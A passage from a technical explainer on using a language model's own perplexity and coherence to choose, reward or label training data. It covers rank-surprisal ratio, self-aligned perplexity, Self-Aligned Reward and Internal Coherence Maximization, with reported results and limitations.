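| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2.16 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.29 | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.90 | 42.7% |

The best teacher had a middling perplexity. Yang and colleagues suggest that a good example is unexpected but still plausible to the student, and they propose a score to find such examples:

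rank–surprisal ratio = Σ rank / Σ (−ln p)

A token's rank is 1 if the student gave it the highest probability, 2 if the second highest, and so on, capped at 100. Lower ratios are better. A top-ranked token with a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 9.5, while a second-ranked token with a probability of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.87. A 60th-ranked token with a probability of 0.001 has a ratio of 8.7, so the score also penalizes text that is unfamiliar to the student.

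The ratio's correlation with results after training averaged 0.86 in absolute value, compared with 0.49 for average negative log-probability. The researchers also used the ratio to pick one of 33 solutions to each problem for training. Qwen2.5-7B then reached 53.2% accuracy, compared with 46.4% when they picked the most probable solution and 45.7% when they picked at random. But all the training data was mathematical, and lowering the rank limit from 100 to 50 reduced the correlation to 0.70, so the ratio may need adjusting for other data.

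### Self-aligned perplexity

A model may find an answer easy to predict even though it would rarely write one like it. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that highly redundant answers often had low perplexity for this reason. They argue that familiarity should instead mean similarity to the answers a model would actually give:

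familiarity of ŷ = Σ P(y) × s(y, ŷ)

Here P(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and s measures how similar y is to the candidate ŷ. If only identical answers count as similar, the expression reduces to the probability of ŷ, and close paraphrases add nothing to it.

Calculating the full sum is impractical, so Ren and colleagues approximate it with a prompt. To find which combination of teacher and instructions would produce the best training answers, a developer first has the target model answer about 50 questions. For each question, the developer then shows the model its own answer to a different question, tells it to follow that style strictly, and calculates the perplexity of the teacher's answer. Using a different question prevents the model from copying the content. The developer averages the perplexities for each combination and uses the one with the lowest average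 to generate the full training set.

In one case, Mistral 7B reached 62.7% on GSM8K after training on step-by-step answers and 59.2% after training on Claude's direct answers. Ordinary perplexity was lower for the direct answers (1.96 against 2.09), but self-aligned perplexity was lower for the step-by-step ones (2.26 against 2.45).

The overall gains were small. Choosing strategies by self-aligned perplexity gave an average accuracy of 64.19% across three models and a wide range of tasks, compared with 62.97% for the average strategy, and beat the best single strategy by 0.66 percentage points. The lead over the average strategy grew from 1.3 to 3.5 points on tasks where additional training examples helped most. On tasks where additional examples helped at least somewhat, choosing by a trial run with 100 examples from each strategy worked nearly as well, averaging 64.8% against 65.2% for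 self-aligned perplexity. The main practical advantage of self-aligned perplexity is therefore that it needs no trial training.

### Choosing a model's own dialogue responses

In an early study of dialogue, *Self-training with Two-phase Self-augmentation for Few-shot Dialogue Generation*, Du, Chen and Ji (2022) combined familiarity with a measure of how much the model might still learn. They worked with booking and information systems, which turn a structured instruction such as "inform (area = west; choice = many)" into a sentence. They had about 50 human-written examples for each subject, such as restaurants, and thousands of instructions without responses.

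The model wrote a response to each instruction. The researchers then calculated each response's probability several times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time. They treated a low average probability as a sign of a bad response, and a low variance as a sign that the model had little left to learn from it. They kept responses that were above average on both measures, had the model rewrite them with a method meant to reduce errors, and trained it on the rewritten versions.

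The table compares four selection rules for restaurants. BLEU measures word overlap with human responses, and the error rate is the share of required details that were missing or redundant.

| Average probability | Variance | BLEU | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 32.72 | 1.62% |
| Low | High | 32.24 | 1.62% |
| High | Low | 33.18 | 2.28% |
| High | High | 36.48 | 2.60% |

The chosen rule produced the most human-like wording but also the most errors. Without any self-generated data, the model had a BLEU score of 34.62 and an error rate of 1.95%, so for restaurants the method improved wording but made responses somewhat less accurate. The study scored only single responses, so it does not show whether the rule would select good long conversations.

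### Self-Aligned Reward

Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, use perplexity to refine a reward for correct answers. They calculate an answer's perplexity twice, once with the question in the context and once without it:

reward = correctness + α × (perplexity without question − perplexity with question) / perplexity without question

Correctness is 1 or 0, and α sets the weight of the perplexity term, which is limited to between −1 and 1. Suppose the question is how many ducks a farmer has left after selling 7 of 16, and the perplexities are as follows.

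| Answer | With question | Without question | Perplexity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16 − 7 = 9, so the farmer has 9 ducks left." | 1.5 | 12 | 0.88 |
| "Let's work through this carefully, one step at a time." | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.08 |

A reward for low perplexity would favour the generic answer. That answer scores low here because it is almost as predictable without the question as with it, while the numbers and ducks in the first answer are hard to predict unless the model has seen the question.

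Padding lowers the score for the same reason. The question raises the log-probabilities of the first answer's tokens by an average of 2.08. If that answer has 10 tokens, adding 30 generic tokens that gain only 0.1 each reduces the average gain to 0.59 and the perplexity term to 0.45.

But "16 + 7 = 23" also depends on the question, and might score just as high as the right answer. Han and colleagues published combined scores for six types of answer to 200 mathematics questions. Subtracting the part that comes from correctness leaves the contribution of perplexity, relative to the average of the six types:

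| Type of answer | Contribution of perplexity |
|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 0.65 |
| Correct but redundant | 0.50 |
| Partly correct, wrong final answer | 0.49 |
| Completely wrong or irrelevant | −0.94 |
| Correct answer without reasoning | −0.54 |
| Wrong answer without reasoning | −0.18 |

The perplexity term clearly penalizes irrelevant answers, but it barely distinguishes a correct but redundant solution from a partly correct one. Among answers without reasoning, it rewards wrong ones more than correct ones.

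Han and colleagues trained four small models with GRPO, with and without the perplexity term. The table gives average accuracy and length, in tokens, on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, with perplexity term | Length, GRPO | Length, with perplexity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.4% | 54.1% | 763 | 602 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1% | 71.4% | 1,031 | 894 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.9% | 46.2% | 448 | 368 |
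| Gemma 3 1B | 31.8% | 32.2% | 1,866 | 1,017 |

All four models became slightly more accurate, and their answers became 13% to 45% shorter. These gains are useful but fall short of the paper's claim of at least 4% higher accuracy and 30% shorter answers than GRPO. With PPO, accuracy rose for two models and fell for the other two. The perplexity term also didn't always help on logic problems. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on one test was 57.4% with the term and 67.6% without it.

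### Internal Coherence Maximization

A developer with no answer key can have the model label the data itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together. Each example is a claim, such as a proposed answer to a question, and the label is "True" or "False". The method scores the whole set of labels:

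score = α × Σ ln P(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The first part, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For one-token labels, maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing the labels' perplexity under these predictions.

Suppose the claims are "3 + 4 = 7", "3 + 4 = 8", "5 + 6 = 11" and "5 + 6 = 12". If the first three labels are True, False and True, the model can easily infer that the labels mark correct sums and predict False for the fourth. Labelling every claim True would also make the labels predictable, but would break a rule that two different answers to one question cannot both be true.

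Trying every combination of labels is impossible for a large dataset, so the program starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, which helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. The developer then trains the model on the finished set.

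The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after training on different labels. The Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and each human label came from one annotator. The last task is to identify which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% |
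| GSM8K solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% |

People got only about 60% right on the last task, so human labels would have been poor training data for the ability that ICM drew out. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, then used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant's average score matched that of one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another reward model, not from users.

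*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's agreement with human labels rose from 65% to 86% on everyday morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of which situation is more pleasant.

### When the most coherent labels are wrong

ICM can find only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning ones it readily uses to interpret the examples. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

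A more worrying failure is finding a different concept from the intended one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its earlier labels as a guide. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) had found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

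Canavan and colleagues wanted labels for the factual accuracy of political statements, but nearly every method's labels matched political leaning more closely. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. The methods were about as confident on political value judgements as on mathematics, even though only the mathematics problems had definite answers.

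In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why coherence often works anyway. They define coherence as the joint probability of a model's answers to many questions, and argue that the supervision comes from pretraining. They prove that, within a certain class of methods, favouring coherent answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces the true answers. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood may be far from that process, so its most coherent answers may be false. The proof also assumes that some correct labels are available. For training with no labels, as in ICM, they offer only a conjecture.

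### How much the outside checks matter

The methods rely on outside information to very different degrees.

| Method | What the model's probabilities decide | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Self-aligned perplexity | Which style of answer to train on | Teachers had the right answers, and a program checked their work |
| Dialogue selection | Which responses to keep | Human examples and a program that checks for required details |
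| Self-Aligned Reward | Which answers earn extra reward | An answer key |
| ICM | The labels themselves | A task description and a rule against contradictions |

Han and colleagues removed the correctness reward and trained Qwen3-4B only on the term that compares perplexity with and without the question. Its answers averaged only 84 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 53.0% to 21.0%. Training only on a reward for low perplexity gave an accuracy of 55.5%. The comparison is useful for refining a correctness reward, but it was a very poor replacement for one.

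The check in the dialogue study made a smaller difference. Without the program that removed responses with missing or incorrect details, the error rate for restaurants rose from 2.60% to 3.90%. Ren and colleagues did not test self-aligned perplexity with unchecked teacher answers, so their results do not show whether it would avoid answers that are fluent but wrong.

ICM's rule against contradictions mattered more on Alpaca than on TruthfulQA. Without it, the search nearly always gave every Alpaca example the same label, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. The rule is also a weak check on truth, because it prevents two different answers from both being labelled true but doesn't determine which one is right, and it would allow every answer to be labelled false.

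A developer can detect such failures by comparing some of the labels with known answers. But ICM is most useful where nobody has those answers, and Canavan and colleagues warn that its failures could then go unnoticed. They give the example of using such methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice.
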